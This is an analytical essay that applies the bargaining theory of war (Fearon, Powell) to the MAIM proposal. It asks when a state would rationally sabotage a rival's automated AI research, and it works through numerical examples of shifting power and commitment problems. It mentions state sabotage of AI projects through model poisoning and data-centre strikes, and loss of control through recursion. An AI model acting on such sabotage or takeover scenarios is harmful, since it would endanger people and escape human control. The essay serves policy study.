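# Preventive War and the Deterrence of AI Recursion: What Bargaining Theory Says About Threatened Sabotage

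## Recursion, threatened sabotage and the bargaining view of war

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for stopping any one state from using artificial intelligence (AI) to dominate the rest. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI). They argue that a state that sees a rival's AI project heading for dominance will sabotage it, and that the expectation of sabotage should deter states from seeking it. One way to check this reasoning is to use the bargaining theory of war, which political scientists developed to explain why states fight even though fighting harms both sides.

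Suppose country A has an AI project whose managers expect to hand the research over to AI systems within a year, and country B's intelligence service finds out. B's leaders believe that after the handover A may pull so far ahead that nothing B does will matter. They can wait, and hope that they are wrong or that A will treat them well. They can bargain, asking A to slow down or admit inspectors and offering something in return. Or they can attack, with anything from malicious code to missiles. A's leaders know that B faces this choice, and they have to decide whether to go ahead anyway.

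### Recursion and decisive advantage

The handover is called an intelligence recursion, or recursion for short. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) repeats the original paper's definition, under which AI systems do AI research and development (R&D) entirely on their own, whereas today they only assist with it. In AI-assisted R&D, engineers use AI systems to write code and suggest experiments, but the number of engineers and their working hours still limit the pace. Under recursion, the AI systems pick the experiments, run them and build their own successors, which then do the same job faster. A government could then add researchers by running more AI systems on additional chips.

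In practice the line is blurry. Oscar Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the automation of research happens by degrees. (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.) A state could gradually add computing power and lengthen its training runs, and its rival might never find an obvious moment to object. Hendrycks and Khoja still treat recursion as the activity most worth deterring. They think a vague line can deter, and point out that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.

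B's leaders fear recursion because A's lead might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and to keep that position. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* equates it with complete world domination. That may take much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party perhaps also has to be safe from any attack, now or later. Russia, for example, could destroy most American cities but cannot dictate American policy. The capability required also rises over time, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Delaney adds that the advantage depends on the size of the gap. A country that reaches superintelligence a week before its rival has gained little if the rival stays nearly level.

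### The argument for threatened sabotage

The case for MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, has four steps.

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival. It could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and it might even undermine nuclear deterrence.
2. Rivals will not wait for that to happen, because they cannot trust any assurance of peaceful use.
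3. Sabotage is comparatively easy. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax (they were writing in September 2025), and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.
4. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from a bid for dominance, and so it holds back.

Fear of domination is only part of B's motive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the risks of advanced AI itself alongside a rival's decisive advantage, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that recursion is a plausible way for a state to lose control of what it builds. A believable promise of good behaviour from A would help if B fears domination, but not if B fears that A's leaders will lose control of their own system. A's leaders would also suffer from that accident, which gives them their own reason to slow down.

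Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping others' perception of risk to influence what they do. Nuclear deterrence does this by threatening to retaliate for an attack. Under MAIM, by contrast, B sabotages A's project when B comes to see it as an imminent threat, whether or not A has attacked anyone, and A need not learn who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. So if MAIM fails to deter, a state attacks because it fears its rival's future strength, and the bargaining theory of war tries to explain that kind of attack.

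*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the same arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage". States might carry out sabotage, escalating from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres, or the threat alone might be enough to make them police themselves. Either way, stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it.

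The name MAIM covers both a prediction and a recommendation, so people who argue about it often misunderstand one another. Delaney separates the two. Descriptive MAIM is the claim that states will behave this way, so that no state reaches superintelligence alone. Normative MAIM is the claim that this is the safest likely path, and that governments should therefore strengthen it. Hendrycks and Khoja hold both views. They expect states to drift into unplanned sabotage, and they want escalation ladders, inspections and talks about red lines to make the situation more stable. Someone who expects sabotage to happen and to end in nuclear war could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation and work against MAIM. Other critics, such as Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the arrangement would hold.

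Delaney also quantifies the prediction, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He estimates a probability of about 70% that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States gets superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he estimates a 60% chance that it takes action that sets American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States gives way rather than risk a world war. The product of these probabilities is about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, and multiplying them is rougher than it looks because, as he says, China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The 25% also includes futures in which China attacks data centres and the United States then backs down, so the probability of successful deterrence in the ordinary sense, where the threat is enough and nobody attacks,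 must be lower.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive attack is one a state makes because it expects that fighting later, against a stronger rival, would be worse. The American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme are an example, because Iran had no nuclear weapon and the attackers were worried about what it could do once it had one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites these attacks as a precedent for sabotaging AI.

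A preemptive attack is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to strike. The usual textbook example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai, though Kurtulus (2007) challenges the description of that war as preemptive in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*.

Writers on AI tend to use "preemptive" for both. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM a form of preemption, and Delaney writes elsewhere of "pre-emptive war" against a state nearing superintelligence. By the definitions above, nearly all of this is preventive, because country A is about to become much stronger rather than about to attack anyone. The choice of word matters because the remedies differ. If B fears a surprise attack next week, A can pull its forces back from the border. If B fears what A will be able to demand in three years, a pullback will help very little,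 and B will want some way to constrain A's behaviour then.

### Why war is a puzzle

James Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the fear of being overtaken is not enough to explain an attack. War costs both sides lives and money, and both know this in advance. Whatever settlement ends a war, the two states would have done better to adopt it at the start. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both why a leader expected to gain by fighting and what kept the two governments from finding a deal that they both preferred.

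Much writing about AI rivalry fails this test. The claim that states will not wait for a rival's superintelligence explains why B might attack, but not why A, whose leaders would much rather keep their data centres, fails to offer B enough to prevent it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that escalation between rational states is unavoidable without cooperative measures. Fearon's question is what would stop rational states from agreeing on those measures.

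In his model, A and B are in dispute over something whose total value is 1. In the AI case, this might be influence over the world that advanced AI will produce, which the two could in principle divide through limits on computing power, access to models or security guarantees. Under a peaceful deal, A gets a share x and B gets the rest, 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A cA and B cB, measured in the same units as the prize. For simplicity, each side cares only about what it gets on average.

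A can expect p − cA from a war, so A prefers any peaceful share larger than that. B can expect 1 − p − cB, so B prefers peace as long as its own share, 1 − x, is larger, which is the same as saying that x is smaller than p + cB. Every deal between these limits is better for both sides than war:

p − cA < x < p + cB

This is the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything.

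Suppose p = 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, for a total of 0.8. War would destroy the remaining 0.2, which the two sides can save by settling. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. At x = 0.6, for instance, A gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. A is stronger and gets the larger share, but its strength gives neither side a reason to fight.

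The result needs three assumptions. First, both governments must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither can prefer an even chance of winning the whole prize or nothing to a guaranteed half, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have had this preference. Third, the prize must be divisible into shares of any size. Fearon thinks none of these assumptions is very demanding.

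Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what a state could win. If the damage from a war stays the same but the prize becomes ten times as valuable, the costs in the example fall from 0.1 to 0.01 each, and the bargaining range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61. A deal still exists, but the governments have far less room for error in reaching it. If a decisive strategic advantage from AI is as large a prize as MAIM's supporters believe, it narrows the range in this way. Nuclear weapons widen it, since a war that could destroy both countries is costly relative to almost any prize.

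### Why bargains fail

If a deal always exists, something must stop states from reaching it. Fearon finds two explanations convincing, private information and commitment problems. He considers a third, an indivisible stake, logically sound but doubts that it applies in practice.

Private information is what one government knows about its own strength or determination that the other does not. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, while B, which has private information, puts its own chance at 0.7. If war costs each side 0.1, A will not take less than 0.5 and B will not take less than 0.6. Those demands add up to 1.1, but there is only 1 to share. In general, no deal can satisfy both sides if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined cost of war.

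Rival states don't simply tell each other what they know about their chances in a war, because each could gain by bluffing and knows that the other could too. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region. Japan offered compromises, but Russia kept refusing them. The Japanese could not talk the Russians out of their confidence. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and a detailed account of how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

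Governments can hide a lot about their AI projects. Delaney notes in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite pictures but can hardly tell which algorithms run inside it or what the resulting systems can do. He expects outsiders to know even less as developers keep their best models in-house for longer. A well-placed spy or a public demonstration would help inform B, but A might have to give away part of its lead to make the demonstration.

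In a commitment problem, both governments may agree on every fact and still fail to reach a deal they would both prefer to war. One of them will later have reason to break the deal, and no world government exists to enforce it. Fearon describes three situations of this kind.

In one of them, whoever strikes first gains an edge. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.65 if it attacks and 0.55 if it waits to be attacked. A will now refrain from attacking only if a deal gives it at least 0.55, and B will refrain only if A gets no more than 0.65, so the range of such deals has halved. If the chances are 0.75 and 0.45, A needs at least 0.65 and B will allow A at most 0.55. No deal is then self-enforcing, although both sides would still prefer many deals to war. This is the extreme case of the logic of preemptive attack, and Fearon doubts that it often causes wars by itself. He does not find European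 leaders reasoning this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of striking first, and they had been at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals.

Preventive war comes from a change in p over time. If A's chance of winning is 0.6 today, both sides can accept A getting a share of 0.6. If that chance will rise to 0.9 next year, both governments know now that A will then want more. A cannot commit to not using its new strength, so if the shift is large enough compared with the costs of war, B does better by fighting today. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the same model list this cause as "shifting power".

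The remaining situation arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there once the islands had improved his position, and the Winter War followed. Advanced chips and the trained models that run on them look like stakes of this sort, because a state that gives some up in one settlement is weaker when it negotiates the next.

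Delaney thinks AI causes the most trouble with commitment. Ordinarily, a state that breaks a treaty loses trade and allies. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, be beyond the reach of such penalties, so whether it kept its earlier promises would depend on its goodwill. He thinks a country that develops superintelligence alone has a more than 50% chance of gaining such an advantage; one reader of his essay put the chance at less than 10%. He adds that B need not object to A's superintelligence itself. If A could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave other countries alone, B would find that far more attractive than risking a nuclear war, but B has no such guarantee.

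An indivisible stake is a prize that cannot be split, or that loses its value when split. If A must have all of it or none, there may be no deal inside the range to agree on. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it describes many real disputes. Most quarrels between states involve several issues, so one side can concede on one in return for gains on another. States can also pay each other, as the United States paid France for Louisiana. They could even take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. When governments reject such schemes, Fearon suspects that domestic politics is usually the cause. In 1870, for example, nobody proposed that two princes alternate on the Spanish throne. Robert Powell (2006) went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when the prize cannot be divided. However, world domination does look like a prize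 that only one state can hold, so indivisibility is harder to dismiss here than it was for the Spanish throne.

A measure that helps with one of these problems can be useless or harmful for another. Inspectors in A's data centres should make war less likely if the problem is hidden information. But if the problem is commitment, they might show B exactly how fast it is falling behind, and Delaney concedes that better knowledge of a rival's AI could raise the risk of war. Does recursion create a problem of hidden information, of commitment or of an indivisible prize? And how large and fast would the shift in power have to be, and how little would B have to lose by attacking, before striking was its best choice?

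## Why a fast shift in power can make war rational

If A's leaders think B may attack before A grows strong, they have good reason to offer B some concessions now and promise more later. Fearon argues that this offer can still fail, because A can concede only a limited amount now and B cannot rely on A's promises.

### The condition, step by step

To show this, Fearon extends his single bargain to a series of bargains, one per period (say, a year). The disputed good yields a benefit worth 1 every year, forever. Each year A demands a share of that benefit, and B either accepts or goes to war. War ends the bargaining permanently because the winner takes the full benefit in every later year.

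Both states care less about the future than the present. A benefit next year is worth δ times the same benefit today, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and a benefit the year after is worth δ². A benefit of 1 every year, starting today and continuing forever, is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total, or 10 if δ is 0.9.

A, the rising state, has a chance p1 of winning a war this year and a higher chance, p2, from next year on. B is the declining state, and a war costs it c.

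We can work backwards from next year. If B fights then, it can expect (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c. A has no reason to leave B with more than that, since that much is enough to keep B from fighting. So from next year onwards, peace is worth exactly as much to B as war.

This year A wants to prevent an attack, so it may be generous. But the most it can hand over is the whole of this year's benefit, which is 1. The best peace B can hope for is therefore worth

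1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c]

and a war this year is worth

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c

B attacks if the war is worth more. Multiplying both expressions by (1 − δ) and cancelling what they share leaves Fearon's condition:

δp2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly how much power A gains, and the right side depends on how much B would suffer in a war. B fights if its decline in power is too large relative to that suffering.

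*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states want a guarantee that A will stay generous next year, but both know it will be worthless once A is dominant. In Fearon's model, B fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by A. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but if Iraq had controlled much of the Gulf's oil, it could have demanded a great deal from the United States.

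B also has a commitment problem. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than giving in to larger demands, A would gain no leverage from its new strength and B would not need to attack now. But A knows that next year B will prefer to give in rather than fight on worse terms.

Something like this happened before the First World War. German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise that it wouldn't, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing, since Russia would have used its new strength whatever its leaders had intended earlier. He doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war. The Germans seem to have hoped at the start of the July crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, and their fear of Russia's growth made them more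 willing to gamble on it.

### A jump and a small step

Let δ be 0.9, so that everything at stake is worth 10, and suppose war reduces B's payoff by 2. A and B are evenly matched this year, so war now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to B.

Suppose that A's chance of winning will jump to 0.95 next year. A war then would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 2 = −1.5 to B, so B won't fight, whatever A demands, and A can take everything from next year on. The most B can get from peace is this year's benefit, which is worth 1. War now is worth 3, so B attacks.

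Now suppose A's chance will rise only to 0.55. A war next year would still be worth 0.45 × 10 − 2 = 2.5 to B, so A would have to leave B with at least that much. The best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25 to B, which is more than 3, so B does not attack. A needs to give B only 0.75 of this year's benefit to prevent an attack.

Fearon's formula is wrong in the jump case unless we add a floor of 0 to the value of B's later years. The formula sets that value to what a later war would be worth, here −1.5, but B can always give in and get 0. Without the floor, B would attack unless c, its losses from fighting, exceeded 35.5, which is more than three times the total value of the stakes. With the floor, B attacks only if 5 − c is greater than 1, so only if c is less than 4, or 40% of that total.

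With c at 2, B's threat to fight next year is no longer credible once A's chance of winning reaches 0.8. Beyond that point A can take everything, so B loses no more from a rise to 0.99 than from a rise to 0.8. To prefer war, B's leaders need only believe that they will soon be too weak to threaten it credibly, even if they don't expect total domination by A.

Setting the floor at zero also assumes that B would lose only the stakes by submitting. If B's leaders also expected to lose something else, such as their lives, and valued that loss at 2, they would accept war costs of up to 5.8.

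The attack would hurt A too, so A has reason to avoid it. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. If war costs A 2 as well, the jump to 0.95 leads to a war that is worth only 3 to A. If A could reliably hold its rise to 0.55, B would accept a total of 3 to stay at peace, and A would get the remaining 7. Similarly, European governments used to expect a state that gained territory to let its neighbours make compensating gains, which gave the neighbours less reason to attack. In the AI case, A might give B chips or accept a limit on its computing power, though the limit would have to hold next year too.

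### Powell's general condition

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found a single condition behind Fearon's preventive war and several other kinds of conflict. Powell (2004) had found the same problem in models of coups, secessionist wars and laws that one party writes to be hard for the next to undo.

Call what each side can expect from fighting its war value. If the two war values add up to less than everything at stake, the difference is the surplus that peace saves. Powell showed that bargaining must break down somewhere if

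δ × (A's war value next year) − (A's war value this year) > surplus

The left side is the shift in power over one period, so war comes when the shift is larger than the surplus. A will never accept less next year than it could get by fighting then, so the most it can credibly promise B is everything above that amount. If that promise plus the whole of today's stake is worth less to B than a war now, A can't offer enough to prevent the war.

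Powell's condition is harder to meet than Fearon's, as the jump case shows. Suppose again that war costs A 2. Each side's war value this year is 3, so the surplus is 10 − 6 = 4. After the jump, A's war value is 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, which is worth 6.75 today. The shift is 6.75 − 3 = 3.75, just below the surplus of 4, so war is not certain.

The two results differ because they make different assumptions about who sets the terms next year. If B could hold A to the 7.5 that A would get from fighting, B would keep 2.5, and the best peace would be worth 3.25. In Fearon's model A makes all the demands, so B gets none of the savings from peace. Powell observes that a state with more bargaining power gets a larger share of these savings, which better protects it when power shifts against it. A state facing a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could expect to have almost no say over the terms, so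 Fearon's harsher version seems the better guide to what B's leaders would fear.

Powell also counts the cost of war differently. Fearon treats it as a fixed amount. As states become more patient and δ approaches 1, the stakes grow without limit and a fixed cost becomes trivial beside them. Powell finds it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction d of everything in dispute. For very patient states, the condition then becomes

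(rise in A's chance of winning) > d/(1 − d)

If war destroys 10% of the stakes, a rise in A's chance of winning of just over 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If it destroys 20%, the rise has to exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, no rise is large enough, because a probability cannot rise by more than 1. In this version, B has no rational case for a preventive war that would destroy half the stakes, however fast A is growing, but it may still have a case for an attack it expects to stay small.

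In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) summary of Powell's argument, a first-strike advantage also creates a large, rapid shift in power, because B gives A the chance to strike first if it negotiates instead of attacking. In a crisis over recursion, B might therefore face two such shifts at once, a slower one from A's research and a sudden one from the risk that A will attack B's means of sabotage.

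### Speed, and what there is time to pay

Suppose the jump from 0.5 to 0.95 is instead spread over nine years, at 0.05 a year. B no longer attacks. A gives B 0.75 of the benefit in the first year, 0.70 in the second, and so on down to 0.50 in the sixth. By the seventh year B is too weak to threaten war, and A takes everything. B ends up as weak as it would after the jump, but A has had six years in which to give B enough to make attacking not worthwhile.

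The speed of A's rise matters relative to how quickly the two governments can make and carry out settlements. If the rise takes nine years and they can settle terms every year, A never has to compensate the other government for more than a small loss at a time. But if the whole rise happens between one settlement and the next, a single year's benefit has to make up for the entire loss.

Meeting more often would not solve the problem. Suppose A's chance of winning still rises from 0.5 to 0.95 within one year, but the governments renegotiate every month. B's war value falls by about 0.375 from one meeting to the next, while A's entire stake for a month is worth less than 0.1. A still cannot cover the loss, because it can hand over benefits only as they arrive.

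Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, calls this a kind of liquidity constraint, because A will be rich later but cannot spend that wealth now. He suggests that borrowing or aid from third parties could ease the constraint by letting A offer more today. That might work for an ordinary rising state, but a lender to a future hegemon would doubt, as B does, that A would keep its word.

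Suddenness also matters when states bargain over a source of power. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory one state concedes makes the other stronger. Fearon found that the states never fight as long as a small concession changes the odds of victory only a little. War can come when a small concession changes the odds abruptly, as when it includes a mountain pass. For AI, much depends on whether some particular step, such as a larger training run or the removal of the last human researchers, would shift power that abruptly. If automation adds to A's power gradually, the two states have more chances to adjust.

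### Slow shifts that last

A relatively slow shift in power can also cause a war if it persists, though the war may come only after some delay. Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analysed shifts that play out over any number of periods and found that war can happen under a broader set of conditions than earlier work had shown. He sees this as connecting the bargaining models with power transition theory, an older body of work that stresses long-term changes in national power.

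Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so it can miss a slow rise. Suppose B starts out dominant, with A having only a 0.1 chance of winning a war, but A's chance will rise by ten percentage points a year for eight years, to 0.9. Each side would lose only 0.5 by fighting, so the surplus is 1. The shift is 0.85 in the first year and gets smaller after that, so it is always less than the surplus and no single year meets Powell's condition.

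B should still attack at once. A war now is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 to B. If A instead gave B the entire benefit in each of the eight years, that would be worth about 5.7 today, and the most A could credibly leave to B afterward would add about 0.6. Even this peace would be worth only about 6.3 to B. A's rise is slow, but B knows that A can and will wait for it to finish.

In the nine-year rise that stayed peaceful, the states began evenly matched, and B's losses from fighting would have equaled a fifth of the total. Here the declining state is far ahead and would lose little by fighting. Slowing down AI research would therefore not always remove the motive for attack. It would help most where war would already bring heavy losses, and less where B thinks it can stop A's project with small losses.

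### What the symbols stand for in a contest over recursion

| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Meaning for recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per period | The benefit in dispute | One period's influence over what advanced AI produces |
| δ | The weight on next period's benefit | How much leaders care about the years after the handover, given the length of a period |
| p1 | A's chance of winning now | A's chance of prevailing if B attacks before the handover |
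| p2 | A's chance of winning after its rise | A's chance of prevailing once recursion has run for a period |
| c | B's cost of war | Sabotage, retaliation and lost trade, as B's leaders value them |

The length of a period, the easiest of these to overlook, is the time the two governments need to reach a settlement and carry it out. An agreement to limit computing power might take years to negotiate, since each side would want a way to check on the other. If recursion took A from parity to dominance in eight months, the entire shift would happen within one period.

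The ease of sabotage affects p1 and c. If sabotage is as easy as MAIM's supporters believe, B has a good chance of success today at a modest cost, which makes its threat believable but also makes an attack more tempting. If p1 were 0.3 instead of 0.5, a war now would be worth 5 to B instead of 3.

B's leaders would not know p2 and would have to guess whether recursion will work and what it will give A. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three things that rivals of the United States might doubt: that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one to destroy them. Doubts like these make waiting more attractive.

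The jump case gives a rough estimate of how likely B must think the jump is before attacking becomes rational. Suppose B thinks A will jump to 0.95 with probability q, and that otherwise the two will stay evenly matched. If the jump does not happen, B's later years are worth 3, so the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − q). Attacking is better for B if q is above about 26%. If war costs B 3 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 44%. Delaney's figure for the chance that superintelligence brings a decisive advantage, more than 50%, is above both thresholds, and his reader's figure, under 10%, is below both. Their disagreement about what superintelligence could do is therefore enough to decide whether B attacks. B would also have to lower either figure to account for the chance that recursion never leads to superintelligence.

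### A promise without a penalty

In the jump case, A doesn't have to promise much. B would stay at peace in return for all of this year's benefit and 0.22 of the benefit in every later year. A would keep the other 0.78 in those years, which is far better for it than a war. The deal fails only because A would have no reason to give B the 0.22 once it became strong.

If A expected to lose trade and allies worth more than 0.22 a year by breaking its promise to pay, it would keep the promise, and B could believe that it would. A modest penalty from the rest of the world would be enough to prevent the war.

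Delaney uses Ukraine as an example of an ordinary commitment problem. On one reading, Ukraine should accept some territorial losses in exchange for a ceasefire, but it cannot, because without security guarantees Russia might take a little more in a few years and then do it again. Other countries can at least punish Russia for that. Delaney argues that they would have no such leverage over a state with a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, that state's promise of 0.22 a year is only as reliable as its goodwill, and so is a promise of 0.01.

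Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty they call the power shift problem. A's government could put up something valuable today as security for its promise, but if advanced AI made A's economy many times larger, a sum that looks enormous now might look trivial by the time A had to decide whether to keep its word. B would also learn little from A's good behaviour while other states could still push back.

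The two can't rely on repeated dealings to keep them honest, either. People often cooperate because anyone who cheats now will suffer for it later. Fearon explains why this fails when one betrayal can be final. His example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't restrain them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

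Delaney's argument is weak where it assumes that A's lead would be decisive. The required penalty of 0.22 a year is small, and even if A's lead were large, other states might be able to impose it by withholding minerals, markets or military cooperation that A still needed. So A could make a believable promise if it were very powerful but not all-powerful. B's leaders would have to judge beforehand which it would be.

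### How well the assumptions fit

The model treats each country as a single decision-maker, but in the United States private companies are building the most advanced AI, and the government does not command them. Patell and Guest think this matters less than it seems. The government buys AI for military use and has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Rivals may also believe that the companies and the government are closely linked even when they are not. They cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. Still, a government that does not control its companies will find it harder to promise that they will slow down.

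Powell shows that leaders' own interests may lead them to choose war even when their country as a whole would do better with a deal. Suppose leaders have a 50% chance of keeping power if they settle and a 90% chance if they win a war, and that they get nothing if they lose office. They have a 50% chance of winning, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 to them. To do as well from a settlement, they would need 81% of the prize for their country, because they have only an even chance of still being in power. The rival will concede no more than 55%, so the leaders choose war.

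The assumption that war settles the matter permanently fits sabotage less well. In Fearon's model, if B wins, it gets the full benefit in every later year. A cyberattack that set A's project back by six months would gain B far less, though it would also cost much less than a war. Applying the formula to sabotage therefore means reducing both the prize and the cost, c.

A final war can also be attractive when neither state is rising, because it could end the expense of staying armed. Powell notes that most models count what fighting destroys but not what states spend on arms. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, very patient states can prefer war if it would destroy less than they would otherwise spend on defence.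 To deter recursion, B would likewise have to keep spying on A's laboratories and stay ready to strike, possibly for decades, and its leaders might at some point decide that a single large attack would cost less.

The assumption most open to challenge is that A's rise is unavoidable. Fearon's p2 arrives next year whatever anyone does, much as a population grows, but A's leaders choose whether to pursue recursion. In the jump case, A can expect 0.7 a year, worth 7 in total, if they hold back and B stays at peace, but only 3 if they go ahead and B attacks. Leaders who know that B will see what they are doing should therefore hold back. So the condition that makes war rational when a shift is unavoidable also makes B's threat believable when the shift is a choice, though this argument weakens if A can hide its project.

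Powell doubts that the large shifts his condition requires are common, because a state that sees itself falling behind can usually spend more on arms. B could likewise put more money into its own AI projects. Whether that would be enough depends on how quickly A's lead grows once AI systems are doing the research.

Finally, the model has only two players. Powell can easily imagine a third state changing sides and greatly shifting the balance between the other two. He cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 civil wars, drawn at random from 139, which found that wars tended to end when foreign support for one side changed. With AI, a third state could offset part of A's gain by joining B, or add to that gain by cutting off B's supply of chips. Several states might also fear A's project, and each might prefer to let another take the risk of attacking it.

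Even with two players, it is not always obvious which one is declining. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) notes that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will keep the peace, because waiting favors them. But the paper counts Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak, rising states that went to war.

In a race for advanced AI, the leader could become the declining state as soon as its rival started to catch up. Suppose A has reached a 0.95 chance of winning, and B will be level with it again next year. If war costs A 2, attacking now is worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5 to it. Peace is worth at most 7.3, from this year's full benefit and 0.7 in each later year, so A attacks, though the margin is small. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view by a different method.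 They consider AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, and think a preventive war over it is unlikely in absolute terms. But they think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

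## Whether a decisive advantage can be divided

A state that would go to war to keep a monopoly on advanced AI seems to be fighting over something it cannot share. In the models so far, A and B could split the prize into shares of any size. If recursion leads to a prize only one of them can hold, those models may not apply.

The winner-take-all argument has four premises:

1. The first state to complete recursion gains a lead that its rivals cannot close.
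2. That lead gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
3. Half a decisive advantage is worth nothing, because a state either can impose its will on all its rivals or cannot.
4. A deal has to give each state a share of the prize that it prefers to war.

If all four are true, A and B have nothing to bargain over, and each can only try to finish first or stop the other from finishing.

Much of this is common in writing about AI rivalry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of a "strategic monopoly" that would leave rivals at the mercy of one state, and compares sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors' superiority over the Aztecs. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues against a race, but agrees that states would race because they assume superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. According to *Superintelligence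 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), such a state could turn international relations from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, into a hierarchy.

The first two premises are partly about technology, and they could be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* allows that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a contest between two states, treats the size of the winner's advantage as a variable. But if the lead would be decisive, would that be enough to rule out a deal?

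### An all-or-nothing prize

If two equally strong states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, each can expect 0.4 from war. The bargaining range for A's share therefore runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If the prize cannot be split, A's share must be 0 or 1, which are both outside that range, and the state that got nothing would rather fight.

This depends on war doing fairly little damage to each side. If the damage to each were 0.6, fighting would be worth −0.1, and a state would do better to give up the whole prize. An indivisible stake is therefore less of a problem between nuclear powers that expect any fight to become a nuclear war, though each might then hold out in the hope that the other gives in first. It is more of a problem if they think they can keep the fighting small.

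Fearon replies that governments can nearly always add something to the deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Princes once bought, sold and partitioned land quite freely, and Fearon thinks this became harder largely because nationalism made giving up territory more politically damaging at home.

In the example, A could take the whole prize if it gave B other goods worth at least 0.4. A would still have up to 0.6 left, more than it could expect from war. But if A then became dominant, it could take those goods back. Taking turns has the same problem, only worse, because the state that goes first decides whether there is a second turn. Both schemes depend on what A does once it has nothing to fear from B. A lottery avoids this problem because its winner is entitled to everything.

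### Drawing lots instead of fighting

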